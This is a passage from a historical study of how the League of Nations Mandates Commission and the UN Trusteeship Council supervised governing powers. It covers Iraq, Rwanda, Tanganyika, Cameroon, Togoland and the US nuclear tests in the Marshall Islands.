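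On 28 December 1929, New Zealand police fired on a Mau procession in Apia, the capital. They killed at least eight Samoans, including Tupua Tamasese Lealofi III, a high chief and a leader of the movement. The government then outlawed the movement. New Zealand changed its policy only after its own voters elected a Labour government in 1935. The new government recognised the Mau as a legitimate political organisation.

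### Iraq: a ruler that wanted to leave

Britain announced on 4 November 1929 that it would recommend Iraq for League membership in 1932. Membership would end the mandate. Britain had earlier promised to recommend Iraq only if the country made satisfactory progress, but now dropped that condition. *The Proposed Termination of the Iraq Mandate*, an article from the time, remarks on the "unusual spectacle" of a great power trying to convince a sceptical outside body that its dependency was ready for independence.

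Britain stood to gain from Iraq's release, which would end the League's supervision but leave much of Britain's power in place. According to Greenberg's *A World Made Safe for Empire*, another review of Pedersen's history, British policymakers were tired of the Commission's oversight and the cost of occupation. They expected to keep military bases and control of oil production after independence. In June 1930 Britain and Iraq signed a treaty of alliance that would take effect when Iraq joined the League.

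No mandate had ended before, and Article 22 did not say how one should. The Council asked the Commission to propose general conditions for ending a mandate and to advise on whether Iraq met them. The Commission proposed that a territory should have:

- a settled government and an administration able to run essential services;
- the ability to maintain its territorial integrity and political independence;
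- the ability to keep the peace throughout its territory;
- enough money to meet the normal needs of government;
- laws and courts that provided equal and regular justice to all.

The new state also had to give guarantees. According to *Britain's Iraq Mandate*, a January 1932 press report, the most important concerned minorities, and others covered foreigners' privileges and freedom of conscience.

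None of the five conditions required the inhabitants' consent or gave them a right to demand release. The governing power had to propose release, and the Commission would then test the territory against the conditions. The conditions also described a state only at the time of the test, so they could not show whether its government would still protect minorities once Britain was no longer accountable for it.

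Sir Francis Humphrys, the British high commissioner, appeared before the Commission in June 1931. He acknowledged that some Iraqi officials had proved unworthy of their responsibilities, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Iraq Independence Approved by League of Nations Mandates Commission*. But he assured the members that Britain would bear the moral responsibility if Iraq proved unworthy of the confidence placed in it. The members knew less about Iraq than Humphrys did, and his assurance helped to overcome their doubts. Orts had suggested that the former ruler keep a moral responsibility for a limited period after Iraq's admission and guarantee minority rights.

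The Commission completed a special report on Iraq at its session of October and November 1931. On 28 January 1932 the Council agreed in principle to end the mandate, and Iraq joined the League in October 1932. Greenberg considers this a rare case of the Commission having significant influence, because Britain had to share oil interests with Germany and Italy and accept a legal status for minorities. Sharing the oil interests benefited other powers, and the legal status for minorities was weak and nobody enforced it.

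In August 1933 Iraqi troops massacred Assyrians, a Christian minority, in and around the village of Simele. Estimates of the dead range from several hundred to several thousand. Many Assyrian men had served in forces under British command, which made the community especially vulnerable once Britain withdrew. The minority guarantees did not prevent the killings, which came ten months after Iraq joined the League.

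Iraq no longer had to answer to the Commission. The League of Nations' *Minutes of the Twenty-Fourth Session* (1933) show that when the members met that October, their agenda on Iraq was whether to examine Britain's final report on the mandate. The League Council handled the Assyrian question instead and looked for somewhere outside Iraq to resettle survivors. Britain had helped to end supervision by accepting moral responsibility, but it and the League had not agreed what Britain would have to do if the guarantees failed, and there was no procedure for holding Britain to its assurance.

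The Commission's caution about Iraq is still hard to count as a success for the governed people. Greenberg writes that its members doubted whether Arabs were fit for self-rule, a prejudice like the one that led them to reject the Samoan petition. They were right that minorities were at risk, but continuing the mandate would have denied self-government to everyone else in Iraq.

### Did supervision restrain rulers?

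Pedersen argues that the Commission's power came from publicity and from making rulers justify themselves. Greenberg explains that when the Commission exposed misconduct, it might cause outrage in the ruler's capital, which might then change policy. Governments cared enough about their standing to send senior politicians to Geneva. But they also learned what Pedersen calls "the mandate game", in which they described oppression as part of their civilising mission. Greenberg admires Pedersen's book but wonders how much the Commission's work mattered to people in the territories.

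Belgium's response to a famine in Rwanda shows both the effect of the Commission's supervision and its limits. According to *The Guardians* (Gallagher, 2015), another review of Pedersen, the Commission's attention forced Belgium to provide food aid after the famine began in 1928. But Belgium then had Rwandan chiefs force people to grow food. Its member of the Commission defended this as a native tradition, and his colleagues accepted it. By 1930 about 40,000 people had died and 100,000 had fled, yet the Commission congratulated itself on bringing a ruler under control.

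Petitions rarely brought redress. The Nation, citing Pedersen, reports that about 10 per cent succeeded. The Middle Eastern mandates produced 84 per cent of all petitions. Gallagher notes that petitions could still create publicity, organise people living abroad and occasionally change what a ruler wanted to do. But such campaigns needed money and contacts that most villagers in Rwanda or New Guinea did not have.

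The historian Michael Callahan makes a stronger claim for the African mandates. He argues that the system restrained Britain and France there, and that their governments came to treat mandates as different from colonies. One exchange in the League of Nations' *Report on the Work of the Third Session of the Commission* (1923) fits this view. A governing power asked whether volunteers from a mandate could join an armed force from a neighbouring colony. The Commission answered unanimously that this would violate the spirit of the mandate, unless the force was permanently stationed in the territory and served only to defend or police it. The governing power thought the question worth asking, but the exchange does not show whether it followed the answer.

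The Commission also resisted attempts to absorb mandates into neighbouring colonies. The Nation describes how the Commission persuaded the Council to criticise Belgium's attempt in 1925 to merge the administration of Ruanda-Urundi with that of the Congo. Because a merger requires a public law, the Commission could check that law against the text of the mandate without sending anyone to Africa, whereas it needed witnesses to prove that soldiers had used too much force. Callahan's argument is therefore strongest for changes in a territory's legal status, and the violence in Syria and Samoa does not refute it. But limits on such changes do not show that a mandate's inhabitants lived under gentler police or paid lower taxes.

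Antony Anghie, a scholar of international law, draws almost the opposite conclusion. He argues that the mandate system made colonial rule respectable by presenting it as a duty to develop backward peoples. He also argues that it made that rule more thorough, because the detailed information rulers had to collect about labour, health and land helped them manage the population. The Commission's 1923 report supports part of this argument. In it, the Commission asked rulers for the "fullest possible information" on venereal disease and for more detailed accounts. But it also asked how much each ruler had spent directly in the interest of the inhabitants, and a supervisor needs such figures to notice neglect. Valentine Dannevig, the Commission's Norwegian member, worked for years to improve education in the mandates. The Nation reports that 90 per cent of a small education budget in South West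 Africa went to whites. Collecting the figures did not correct the imbalance, and Dannevig came to doubt that she had achieved anything.

There is stronger evidence that League supervision made governing powers look respectable than that it restrained them. France and New Zealand could both cite the League's approval after they had used force, which an ordinary colonial power could not do. Supervision may still have restrained governing powers in other matters. Belgium had to feed people because the Commission was watching, but it could then use the Commission's acceptance to defend forced labour.

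Comparing mandates with neighbouring colonies might show which effect was larger. *Post-war Colonial Administration (Africa)* (Authaler and Michels, 2014) compares them qualitatively and finds more continuity than change. Britain and France brought their usual methods of rule into the mandates. French mandates, for example, kept separate legal systems for citizens and subjects. But the mandates also differed from colonies in ways unrelated to the League. They had changed rulers during the war, some German laws remained in force, and Germans were still major landowners and employers. Because of these differences, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of supervision. Isolating it would require measuring the same outcomes, such as wages or prison sentences, before and after 1920 in mandates and in similar colonies of the same ruler.

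Supervision may also have done harm that such a study would need to count. In 1923 the Commission reported that investors were reluctant to put money into mandates because they thought a ruler might lose its title. It asked the Council for a statement to reassure them and described any transfer of a mandate as a "very remote contingency". Reassuring investors might have brought railways and ports to the territories. But the Commission was also telling rulers, in the same session in which it condemned Hofmeyr's conduct, that they had little reason to fear losing a mandate.

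### When Japan and Germany left

Japan announced in March 1933 that it would leave the League, after the Assembly had condemned its conduct in Manchuria. It kept its mandate over the Pacific islands and continued to send reports for several years, but a government that had left because of public criticism was unlikely to fear more of it. In the deterrence condition, *L* is the loss that follows exposure. That loss had been mostly damage to a ruler's standing with other League members, and Japan showed that a ruler could give up that standing and keep the territory.

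Germany announced in October 1933 that it was leaving the League, and the Commission's agenda for that month records the absence of its German member, Julius Ruppel. The Commission lost a critic whose government had used supervision to limit British and French power. German traders had also had an interest in enforcing the equal-trade clauses, which protected citizens of League members. Germany's interests now shifted away from making the mandates system work and toward getting its colonies back.

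Britain and France then had to consider German claims as well as the Commission's questions. By the later 1930s, British ministers were discussing whether to offer Germany colonial territory to help preserve peace. The inhabitants of a mandate had no vote on such a transfer. The Commission depended on governments to act on its advice, so it could not protect the inhabitants if those governments decided to trade the territory away.

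## The United Nations Trusteeship Council: visits, hearings and deadlines

The League's Commission never inspected a mandate or officially heard a petitioner. The United Nations Charter, which fifty governments signed in June 1945, allowed the Commission's successor, the Trusteeship Council, to do both. Chapters XII and XIII replaced mandates with trust territories and created the Council to supervise the states that governed these territories.

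### What the Charter added

Article 76 made the inhabitants' "progressive development towards self-government or independence" an aim of the system in every territory. The wording was a compromise reached at the founding conference in San Francisco, where China and the Soviet Union wanted the Charter to mention independence, while Britain and France preferred self-government alone. The Charter set no date, but people in a trust territory could now ask for independence as one of its stated goals. The League had refused to consider petitions to end a mandate.

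Rulers accepted these terms partly because a territory came under supervision only if they agreed. States could have volunteered their ordinary colonies, but none did. South Africa refused to convert its mandate into a trusteeship, and the United States took Japan's former Pacific islands as a "strategic" territory answerable to the Security Council. The system covered eleven territories, ten of them former mandates. Their rulers drafted most of the trusteeship agreements, which the UN General Assembly then approved. The agreements gave the rulers more freedom to build military bases than the League had allowed.

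The League had appointed experts to its Commission, but the members of the Trusteeship Council were states. Half of them governed trust territories. The rest were the permanent members of the Security Council that had no trust territory, plus enough elected states to make the two groups equal. The UN Trusteeship Council's *Official Records* list twelve members in early 1955. Australia, Belgium, Britain, France, New Zealand and the United States governed trust territories, while China, El Salvador, Haiti, India, Syria and the Soviet Union did not.

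The Council's even split between ruling and non-ruling members favoured the rulers because, under the United Nations' *Rules of Procedure of the Trusteeship Council* (1956), a proposal that tied twice failed. If each half voted as a bloc, the Council could not criticise a ruler or grant a hearing that the rulers opposed. In 1955, for example, a man from French Cameroon asked the Council to reconsider its refusal to hear him, and his request failed on a vote of six to six.

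The Council worked under the authority of the General Assembly, where every UN member had a vote and the governing powers were a small minority. The Assembly's Fourth Committee, which dealt with colonial questions, also heard petitioners, so people the Council had refused could try the Committee instead.

### Letters, hearings and visits

Article 87 allowed the Council to consider rulers' reports, examine petitions and send periodic visits. The yearly report and the questioning of the ruler's representative continued much as they had under the League of Nations. Petitions changed more, because anyone could write directly to the UN Secretary-General without going through the ruler. The ruler then had three months to comment. The Council normally rejected disputes that belonged in a local court, but it could consider a complaint that a law itself violated the Charter. It also circulated anonymous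 letters but did not normally examine them individually. Petitioners who handed a letter to a visiting mission had less protection, because the mission had to give the local authorities a copy.

The Council began holding hearings in 1947, its first year, when Sylvanus Olympio came from French Togoland to speak for the Ewe people. Between 1955 and 1959 it considered 29 requests for hearings and refused 12, including 11 from French Cameroon, according to *Article 87*, part of the United Nations' official survey of how its bodies applied the Charter, and its sequel.

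For each visit, the Council asked two ruling states and two other states to nominate one person each. It then confirmed the nominees, who were usually diplomats from those states' delegations to the Council. The UN paid their expenses and supplied a secretariat, and they answered only to the Council while they travelled. However, the state ruling the territory had to agree to the timing, and its local officials assisted the mission throughout the territory, so the missions were less independent in what they saw than in their finances.

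The Council divided the territories into three regions, East Africa, West Africa and the Pacific, and normally visited one region a year, so a territory could expect inspectors every third year. Any further visit required the ruler's consent. In 1955 France refused to accept a special mission to study the future of Togoland, arguing that Article 87 allowed only periodic visits. The Council gave the task to a regular mission instead. The United Nations survey for 1959 to 1966 shows that the Council did the same in 1960, when it told a regular mission to investigate the causes of violence in Ruanda-Urundi.

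The table shows petitions that the Council examined individually between 1947 and 1959, and the length of the last two visits in that period. The visit lengths, in days, come from the later surveys and from the first United Nations volume, which covers the period up to 1954.

| Territory | Petitions examined individually | Days on the last two visits before 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| French Cameroon | 1,519 | 32 (1955), 23 (1958) |
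| Italian Somaliland | 852 | 23 (1954), 20 (1957) |
| Tanganyika | 216 | 36 (1954), 40 (1957) |
| British Togoland | 169 | 13 (1952), 16 (1955) |
| All eleven territories | 3,956 | |

About 3,000 of these petitions came from the six territories that had been B mandates. The League had received little more than fifty from the same places in two decades. The Council also dealt with 12,276 petitions that were anonymous or raised general questions, without examining them individually. The visits were short for the size of the territories. The 1954 mission had 36 days for Tanganyika, which is larger than France and Germany combined. The first mission to British Togoland, in 1949, stayed eight days.

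After a visit, the mission sent its report to the ruler and the other Council members, and released it to the public two to four weeks later. The Council discussed the report together with the ruler's written reply and annual report. It then adopted a resolution that noted the findings and invited the ruler to give them "careful consideration". The Charter gave the Council no power to penalize a ruler that did not act on the findings.

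### Tanganyika: a timetable the Council rejected

In 1954 a mission proposed that the Council set Britain a timetable for Tanganyika's political development, with self-government in roughly 20 to 25 years. The members from El Salvador, India and the United States supported the proposal, but the chairman, from New Zealand, dissented from all the major recommendations.

On 9 March 1955 the British colonial secretary, Alan Lennox-Boyd, told the Commons that a timetable was "wholly unacceptable", as Hansard (1955) records. He complained that the mission had listened too much to the Tanganyika African National Union (TANU), a party less than a year old, and too little to chiefs and elected councils. He conceded that the UN could inquire into the administration of a trust territory and that Britain had to give it every facility. But he insisted that only the British government could decide whether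 to carry out any recommendation.

This was an accurate account of the Council's powers, and Britain's allies did not try to stretch them. Mason Sears, the American on the mission, had supported the timetable. On 25 February he had to tell the Council that his government opposed it, according to a note to a State Department memorandum by Benjamin Gerig, who had served on the 1949 mission to West Africa. Mission members answered only to the Council while travelling, but took instructions from their governments again once they were back in New York. A letter published by the U.S. Department of State suggests that Britain was easily annoyed. Its writer thought Britain might protest over an American position that included more "indigenous participation in government". In May Lennox-Boyd reported that the Council had not endorsed the mission's main political proposals, including the timetable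 (Hansard).

TANU still gained from the episode. Its president, the schoolteacher Julius Nyerere, addressed the Council in New York on 7 March, two days before Lennox-Boyd spoke in London. He supported the mission's recommendations but did not demand immediate independence. He asked for elected representatives and for a declaration that Tanganyika's future government would be primarily African. The UN Trusteeship Council's *Official Records* show that the Council heard Sir Charles Phillips at the same session. Phillips led the unofficial members of Tanganyika's legislature, whom the governor had appointed. The young party thus got a hearing alongside members of the government's legislature, in front of the ruler and the foreign press.

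When Nyerere returned in 1957, the UN Trusteeship Council seated him at its table with the British special representative and Marealle II, paramount chief of the Chagga people. The Syrian delegate asked Nyerere whether he called a rival party "pro-Government" because it supported the government's policies or because he thought the government was funding it.

Britain continued to avoid setting a date for independence. Its representative later told the UN Trusteeship Council that Britain was determined to fulfil the aims of trusteeship but had many problems to overcome first. Yet Tanganyika became independent on 9 December 1961, seven years after the mission's visit. The timetable that Britain had dismissed as unrealistic was too slow by more than a decade. The mission looks timid in hindsight, but neither it nor Britain foresaw how soon independence would come.

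### Italian Somaliland: a date from the start

Somaliland was the only trust territory with a fixed date for independence from the start. Italy had lost the colony in the Second World War, and Britain was occupying it. The four main victors could not agree what to do with Italy's former colonies, so the question passed to the General Assembly. In November 1949 the Assembly decided to make Somaliland independent ten years after approving a trusteeship agreement. It chose Italy to administer the territory, and Italy took over in April 1950.

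The Assembly could impose a deadline because Italy wanted to return to Somaliland and could do so only on the Assembly's terms. Britain, by contrast, already held Tanganyika when it negotiated its agreement and could simply have kept it. Italy did not join the UN until December 1955, so for more than half of the period it had no vote in the Council that judged it.

The Assembly also stationed a UN Advisory Council of Colombia, Egypt and the Philippines in Mogadishu, the capital, to supervise Italy's administration. Italy had to keep the Advisory Council informed and seek its advice, but did not have to follow it. The three governments could submit reports to the Trusteeship Council, and those without a seat there received copies of its petitions and took part in its discussions of Somaliland. Visiting missions spent a total of 62 days in the territory in ten years, while the Advisory Council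 was there all year round. Its presence may help explain why Somalis sent more petitions than the people of much larger Tanganyika did, though rivalry between Somali parties and hostility to Italy's return would also have produced complaints.

The fixed date for independence had the practical advantage that Italy had to plan for elections, a constitution and Somali officials within a known period. The Assembly asked the Council to report separately on how far each of the other territories had progressed towards self-government or independence, but exempted Somaliland because its agreement already set the date. Somaliland still had no agreed border with Ethiopia, however, when it became independent on 1 July 1960.

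The deadline did not help petitioners much either. At a short session early in 1960, the Council left 127 Somali petitions unexamined because no representative of Italy was present to answer them. It examined 307 at its next session, which ended on 30 June, the day before independence. By then Italy could no longer correct most of the wrongs the petitioners described. A supervisor with a deadline has to handle complaints early, while the administration still has time to act on them.

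### British Togoland: putting the question to a vote

British Togoland was a narrow strip that Britain administered together with its neighbouring colony, the Gold Coast. As the Gold Coast approached independence, Britain said it could not govern the strip separately and proposed to unite the two. Many Ewe people opposed this because a colonial border already divided them from relatives in French Togoland, and they wanted to unite with that territory instead.

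The 1955 mission had to find out what the inhabitants wanted. It received more than 200,000 communications, mostly slogans for one option or the other. It forwarded fewer than 100 as petitions and treated the rest as information for its own use. This was reasonable, since a slogan contains no grievance to investigate. But the communications were a poor measure of opinion, since one side may have been better organised and the same people could write more than once.

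The UN therefore supervised a vote on 9 May 1956. Inhabitants could choose union with an independent Gold Coast, or continued trusteeship apart from it while the UN settled their future. Union won with 58 per cent of the vote, by 93,095 to 67,492. On 6 March 1957 the territory became part of the new state of Ghana, and its trusteeship was the first to end.

The vote gave the inhabitants a say that no League procedure had offered them, but the ballot did not include joining French Togoland. Most voters in the southern districts of Ho and Kpandu, where many Ewe lived, chose separation, but the UN counted the territory as a whole and the north outvoted them. Supervising a ballot protects people against fraud and intimidation, but whoever chooses the question and the boundaries of the electorate can still decide much of the result.

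### French Cameroon: too many letters and a banned party

The most complaints came from French Cameroon. The Union des Populations du Cameroun (UPC), founded in 1948, wanted independence and reunion with British Cameroon. Its leader, Ruben Um Nyobè, spoke before the Fourth Committee in 1952, and the party encouraged its supporters to petition the UN. After riots in the spring of 1955, France dissolved the party by decree on 13 July.

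A visiting mission, sent partly to hear complaints, arrived that October but refused to accept letters that came through the dissolved organisations. Their supporters sent these letters on to New York, mainly in large packages. The mission received so many other letters that it could not look at each one. More than 33,000 communications eventually awaited sorting at UN headquarters.

The Council gave the job of sorting the communications to two of its members, Australia and India. On their advice, it selected 506 for its normal procedure, about one in 65. It set aside most of the rest as statements about general problems, which it would consider when it next discussed the territory. For letters about the riots, it reaffirmed an earlier resolution. The Council had to sort the communications because a committee of six diplomats could not investigate tens of thousands of cases. But the volume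 made it easy to overlook a specific account of an arrest or a beating in a letter that also called for independence.

The UN Secretariat had to notify petitioners of the outcome, but because of France's ban, its letters to dissolved organisations came back as undeliverable. France suggested writing to the individuals who had signed. The committee on petitions then voted four to two to leave petitioners out of the relevant resolutions and only note France's observations. In 1956 the Council also voted seven to five against hearing three of the dissolved organisations, because France had declared them illegal.

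Later France declined to comment on petitions from the banned party, and Britain did the same for its part of Cameroon in December 1957. The Charter required the Council to examine petitions "in consultation with" the ruler, and the committee treated a refusal to take part as a reason to stop examining them. It left 82 petitions wholly unexamined in early 1958 and 59 in 1959. The Soviet Union claimed that the Council had also adopted resolutions on more than 700 others without properly examining them. France answered that it had looked into those complaints and made a representative available, and the committee's chairman said the committee had followed the rules.

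Both accounts may be true, and the rules are open to criticism for allowing that. France could no longer hold up petitions as it had under the League, but it could still make them ineffective by outlawing the people who sent them. The Council had no independent investigator to establish the facts. A Soviet delegate later called the examination of petitions a "mere formality", since the Council often did no more than refer petitioners to the ruler's own observations. The Soviet Union had its own reasons to embarrass France, but the committee's usual practice supports the description.

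Meanwhile, French troops fought the UPC's armed wing, and in September 1958 they killed Um Nyobè. The UPC and several governments wanted an amnesty and fresh elections before independence. The mission that visited in late 1958, chaired by Gerig, saw no need for new elections, and in March 1959 the Assembly agreed to end the trusteeship without them. Cameroon became independent on 1 January 1960 under a government that had worked with France, while the UPC remained banned. The Council then closed more than 2,000 outstanding petitions and communications, including 95 that made specific complaints. Independence had ended France's duty to answer them, and nobody else took over that duty.

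### Did the Council bring independence sooner?

Almost every African trust territory was independent by 1962, far sooner than most rulers had expected in 1945. Neighbouring ordinary colonies also became independent, and comparing the two groups gives a rough estimate of what trusteeship added.

| Trust territory | End of trusteeship | Neighbouring colony of the same ruler | Independence | Trust territory was |
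|---|---|---|---|---|
| French Togoland | April 1960 | Dahomey | August 1960 | 3 months earlier |
| French Cameroon | January 1960 | Gabon | August 1960 | 7 months earlier |
| Tanganyika | December 1961 | Uganda | October 1962 | 10 months earlier |
| Tanganyika | December 1961 | Kenya | December 1963 | 2 years earlier |
| Ruanda-Urundi | July 1962 | Belgian Congo | June 1960 | 2 years later |

If trusteeship had been the main cause of independence, supervised territories should always have become independent before unsupervised ones, and by a wider margin. But Belgium left the Congo, which the UN did not supervise, two years before it left Ruanda-Urundi, which the UN did. Kenya's large and politically powerful white settler population is also an obvious local explanation for its delay.

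The comparison could understate the Council's effect, because progress in a trust territory also helped neighbouring colonies. Politicians in Kenya and Uganda could point to Tanganyika, and Britain brought forward the independence of its own Somali protectorate to June 1960 so that it could unite with the Italian territory. In both cases, a concession under trusteeship would have sped up independence next door and narrowed the gap between trust territories and colonies. But colonies also influenced trust territories. British Togoland left trusteeship in 1957 because the Gold Coast, an ordinary colony, was becoming independent.

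Nationalist organisation explains more of the speed of independence than the Council does. TANU won 70 of the 71 seats in Tanganyika's 1960 election, after which Britain could have stayed only by governing against the opposition of nearly every elected politician in the territory. Britain had just spent years suppressing the Mau Mau revolt in Kenya, and France was fighting a long war in Algeria, so both knew how much money and how many soldiers it would take to hold a colony by force. The Council's hearings gave TANU useful publicity, but the party won its votes through branches and meetings in Tanganyika.

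The Cold War both strengthened and weakened the pressure on colonial powers. The Soviet Union used the Council to attack colonial rule, and the United States did not want new African states to think it sided with the colonisers. But it also needed Britain and France as allies, and in 1955 it opposed the timetable for Tanganyika. France presented the UPC as a communist movement, which made Western governments less willing to defend its right to petition. By December 1960, when the Assembly called for rapid steps to end colonialism everywhere, many former colonies had joined the UN and voted there. They applied the same pressure to colonies that had never been under trusteeship.

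The UN had a clearer effect on how some territories became independent, and French Togoland is the best example. France held its own referendum there in October 1956 and then asked the Assembly to end the trusteeship. The Assembly declined and sent a commission in 1957 to see how the territory's new institutions worked. It then appointed a commissioner to supervise elections in April 1958. Olympio, who had petitioned the UN in 1947, led the opposition to victory over the parties France had favoured. Without the trusteeship agreement, France would not have needed the Assembly's consent, and the government in office in 1956 could have led the country to independence without first facing that election.

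## Nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands and phosphate mining on Nauru

By the late 1950s Britain and France were preparing to leave their African trust territories, and the United Nations could still influence how they left. In the Pacific, the United States needed a remote place to explode nuclear weapons and used the Marshall Islands. Australia, Britain and New Zealand wanted cheap phosphate for fertiliser and mined it on Nauru. Neither the test site nor the phosphate would have been easy to find elsewhere.

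### The strategic trust territory

In March 1946 the United States, which had captured the Marshall Islands from Japan, moved the people of Bikini atoll off their land. It exploded two atomic bombs there in July. It did not offer to put the islands under trusteeship until February 1947, and then only as a "strategic" area. The UN Charter gave oversight of such areas to the Security Council, where the United States had a veto, rather than to the General Assembly.

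The UN Security Council's *Resolution of 2 April 1947* (1947) sets out the terms of the American trusteeship. Article 6 obliged the United States to protect the inhabitants' health and protect them against the loss of their land. Article 5 entitled it to build bases and station troops. Under Article 13, the UN could examine reports and petitions and send visiting missions as in other trust territories, but the United States could decide how far this applied in any area it closed "for security reasons". Article 15 ruled out any change to the agreement without American consent.

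The American representative promised not to veto amendments to the draft agreement, because his government was also a party to it. But he added that the United States could withdraw the draft if the Council adopted changes it disliked, according to the United Nations' *Article 83*, a survey of how UN bodies applied the rules on strategic areas. American forces already held the islands, so withdrawing the draft would have left the United States in possession of them without a supervisor. One member proposed that the Security Council be able to alter or end the agreement on its own, but the others rejected the idea.

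In March 1949 the Security Council asked the Trusteeship Council to look after the inhabitants' political, economic and social progress. The survey, which runs to the mid-1950s, records no later Security Council decision on strategic areas. The United States used the closure clause only to keep visiting missions away from Bikini and a second test site, Eniwetok. It gave notice of both closures, but the Security Council never considered them. Nobody lived on the two atolls by then, but the closures kept the missions from examining the land to which the exiles hoped to return.

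### Bravo and the petition

The United States carried out 67 nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958.

| Year | Tests |
|---|---|
| 1946 | 2 |
| 1948 | 3 |
| 1951 | 4 |
| 1952 | 2 |
| 1954 | 6 |
| 1956 | 17 |
| 1958 | 33 |

The largest nuclear test in the Marshall Islands was Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States exploded at Bikini on 1 March 1954. Its yield was 15 megatons, about two and a half times what its designers expected. Radioactive dust fell on the inhabited atolls of Rongelap and Utirik, and the United States took two days or more to evacuate them.

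On 20 April the islanders petitioned the UN. The US Mission to the United Nations' *Petition from the Marshallese People Concerning the Trust Territory of the Pacific* (1954) contains the full text, which describes burns, nausea, hair loss and falling blood counts. It says that the people of Rongelap would have avoided much of the danger if they had known not to drink the water after the dust settled. The petitioners asked the United States to stop the tests at once. If the tests were "absolutely necessary" for the well-being of all the people of the world, they asked for:

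- the removal of people and their valuables to a safe distance before each explosion;
- safety instruction for everyone in the area;
- money for land, houses and possessions that people had to leave behind;
- training for Marshallese medical staff in detecting and avoiding the dangers.

Eleven members of a committee of the Marshallese Congress and a hundred other islanders signed the petition about the nuclear tests. The signers included a judge, teachers and the superintendent of schools, and they called the American administration the most agreeable in their memory, so they were hard to dismiss as enemies of the United States.

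A telegram in the US State Department's *Marshallese Petition* shows that American agencies drafted a statement of great regret to release with the petition. They were less keen for the Security Council, which was formally responsible for the territory, to take notice. Murphy (1954), the acting secretary of state, agreed that the UN should not send the Security Council a special note and should mention the petition only in the usual annual report. The Security Council would therefore hear of the petition after the Trusteeship Council had dealt with it.

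The Trusteeship Council took up the Marshallese petition in July, after the 1954 tests had ended. India proposed asking the International Court of Justice whether the tests were legal and suspending testing until the court answered. Its representative, V. K. Krishna Menon, argued that a right to build bases did not include a right to test bombs. The Americans replied that the UN had known about the 1946 tests when it approved the agreement. Gerig's *Trusteeship Council Action on the Marshallese Petition Concerning Nuclear Tests* records that only India and Syria supported the main parts of the Indian draft. China and all six ruling powers, including the United States, voted against them, so they would have failed even without the American vote.

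The Council instead adopted a text by Belgium, Britain and France, by nine votes to three. The catalogue entry for the UN Trusteeship Council's *Petition from the Marshallese people* (1954) dates the adopted text to 15 July. The passage reproduced in McCool's *Petitions of the Marshallese and Related Actions* (1956) recommended that if the United States "considers it necessary" to hold more tests, it should make sure that no inhabitants were endangered again. The petitioners had left open whether the tests were necessary for the whole world, and the Council let the United States decide.

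### Publicity, precautions and the Court

The resolution still worried American officials. Mason Sears, the American on the Council who had just helped to defeat India's proposal, wrote on 23 July that the United States could not risk another such accident, because even close allies might then stop supporting it. He also urged prompt payment to the islanders. Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador to the UN, feared that without prompt payment the American promises would look like "sound and fury signifying nothing". Smith (1954), as acting secretary of state, sent both letters to the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the tests, and asked what it was doing in response.

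In March 1956, before the next series of tests, the islanders repeated their petition to a visiting mission. They wrote that the Americans had ignored their first request but had partly met the others. The American representative, Benjamin Gerig, who chaired the 1958 mission to Cameroon, told the Council's petitions committee that President Eisenhower had personally decided to continue after a search found no other suitable site. Gerig described extra weather stations, radiation monitors on sixteen islands, and a danger zone with no inhabited land in it. The Council again accepted the tests, over the opposition of India, the Soviet Union, Burma and Syria. According to the documents that McCool circulated, it did so on 29 March, twenty days after the date of the petition.

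The deterrence condition, *p* × *L* > *g*, gives different results for the two possible breaches, careless testing and testing itself. Everyone knew about the tests, so *p*, the chance that a breach would be exposed, was close to 1, and deterrence depended on whether the loss *L* exceeded the gain *g*. Careless testing saved only the money and time needed for weather stations and patrols, while another disaster like Bravo could have lost the United States its majority in the Council. No later test exposed islanders to fallout as severely as Bravo had. The gain from testing itself was the development of the hydrogen bomb, which far outweighed the loss from a critical resolution, and 53 of the 67 tests came after the first petition.

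The Court was the only threat that might have raised *L* enough. A State Department lawyer, Meeker (1954), in *Reference of Legal Questions re Marshall Islands Nuclear Tests to ICJ*, advised that the American position was "not invincible" and that the government should make every effort to keep the question from the judges. The US State Department's instructions to its delegation, *India’s Proposed Move to Have the General Assembly Seek an Advisory Opinion*, explain that officials did not want to be seen defying an advisory opinion, even though it would not bind the United States. They planned to enlist friendly governments and to insist on a two-thirds majority. In the end, India did not raise the matter at that session.

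By October 1961 the United States was considering new tests in the atmosphere, and its officials were more cautious. In *Letter from Rusk to Seaborg, October 29*, Secretary of State Rusk advised the head of the Atomic Energy Commission to avoid Eniwetok. Rusk would have to defend the tests before the UN, and the Court might order the United States to stop until it had ruled. He also expected the islanders to vote one day on their future and did not want to turn them against the United States. At a meeting a few days earlier, described in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Nuclear Tests in the Trust Territory of the Pacific Islands* (1961), officials agreed to look first at Johnston Island and Christmas Island. They noted that the islanders now had effective lawyers, which they had lacked at about the time of the last tests.

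This is unusually direct evidence that supervision changed a ruler's plans. But *g*, what a ruler gains by testing in one place instead of another, had probably fallen too. In 1956 the United States had claimed to have nowhere else to test, but in 1962 it tested at both alternative sites. Christmas Island also had inhabitants, but it belonged to a British colony, so the Trusteeship Council could not hear them.

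### What the Marshallese received

The Trusteeship Council's 1956 resolution called for urgent settlement of the claims of the Bikini and Eniwetok people, who had waited about a decade. The United States reached a settlement that November. The terms are in the UN Trusteeship Council's *Conditions in the Trust Territory of the Pacific Islands* (1956):

| | Bikini people | Eniwetok people |
|---|---|---|
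| Trust fund | $300,000 | $150,000 |
| Cash | $25,000 | $25,000 |

Both groups also received rights to the islands where they now lived, and the Bikini people received a fifty-foot boat. In return the United States got the right to use their home atolls. Delmas Nucker, the American high commissioner, reported that the islanders were completely satisfied. He was also the official who told the 1961 meeting that they had lacked effective lawyers.

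The settlement covered the use of land and was made before anyone knew how long the contamination would last. The United States returned the people of Rongelap to their atoll in 1957, but they left again in 1985 because they feared radiation. Some of the Bikini people went home in the early 1970s, but the United States had to remove them in 1978 after tests found too much radioactive caesium in their bodies. The UN Trusteeship Council had no medical staff of its own to check whether such returns were safe. In 1979 a petitioner told the Council that, as far as he knew, nobody had carried out a World Health Organization survey that a Micronesian congressman had requested.

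In 1986 the Marshall Islands became self-governing in free association with the United States, and the Security Council formally ended the trusteeship in 1990. Under the 1986 arrangement, the United States paid $150 million to settle all past, present and future claims from the tests. The money financed health care, payments to the affected atolls and a Nuclear Claims Tribunal, which had only $45.75 million for awards. The Tribunal awarded more than $90 million for personal injuries, which it could not pay in full, and had almost nothing left for property damage.

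| Atoll | Property award | Paid from the fund |
|---|---|---|
| Eniwetok | $386 million | $1.6 million |
| Bikini | $563 million | $2.3 million |
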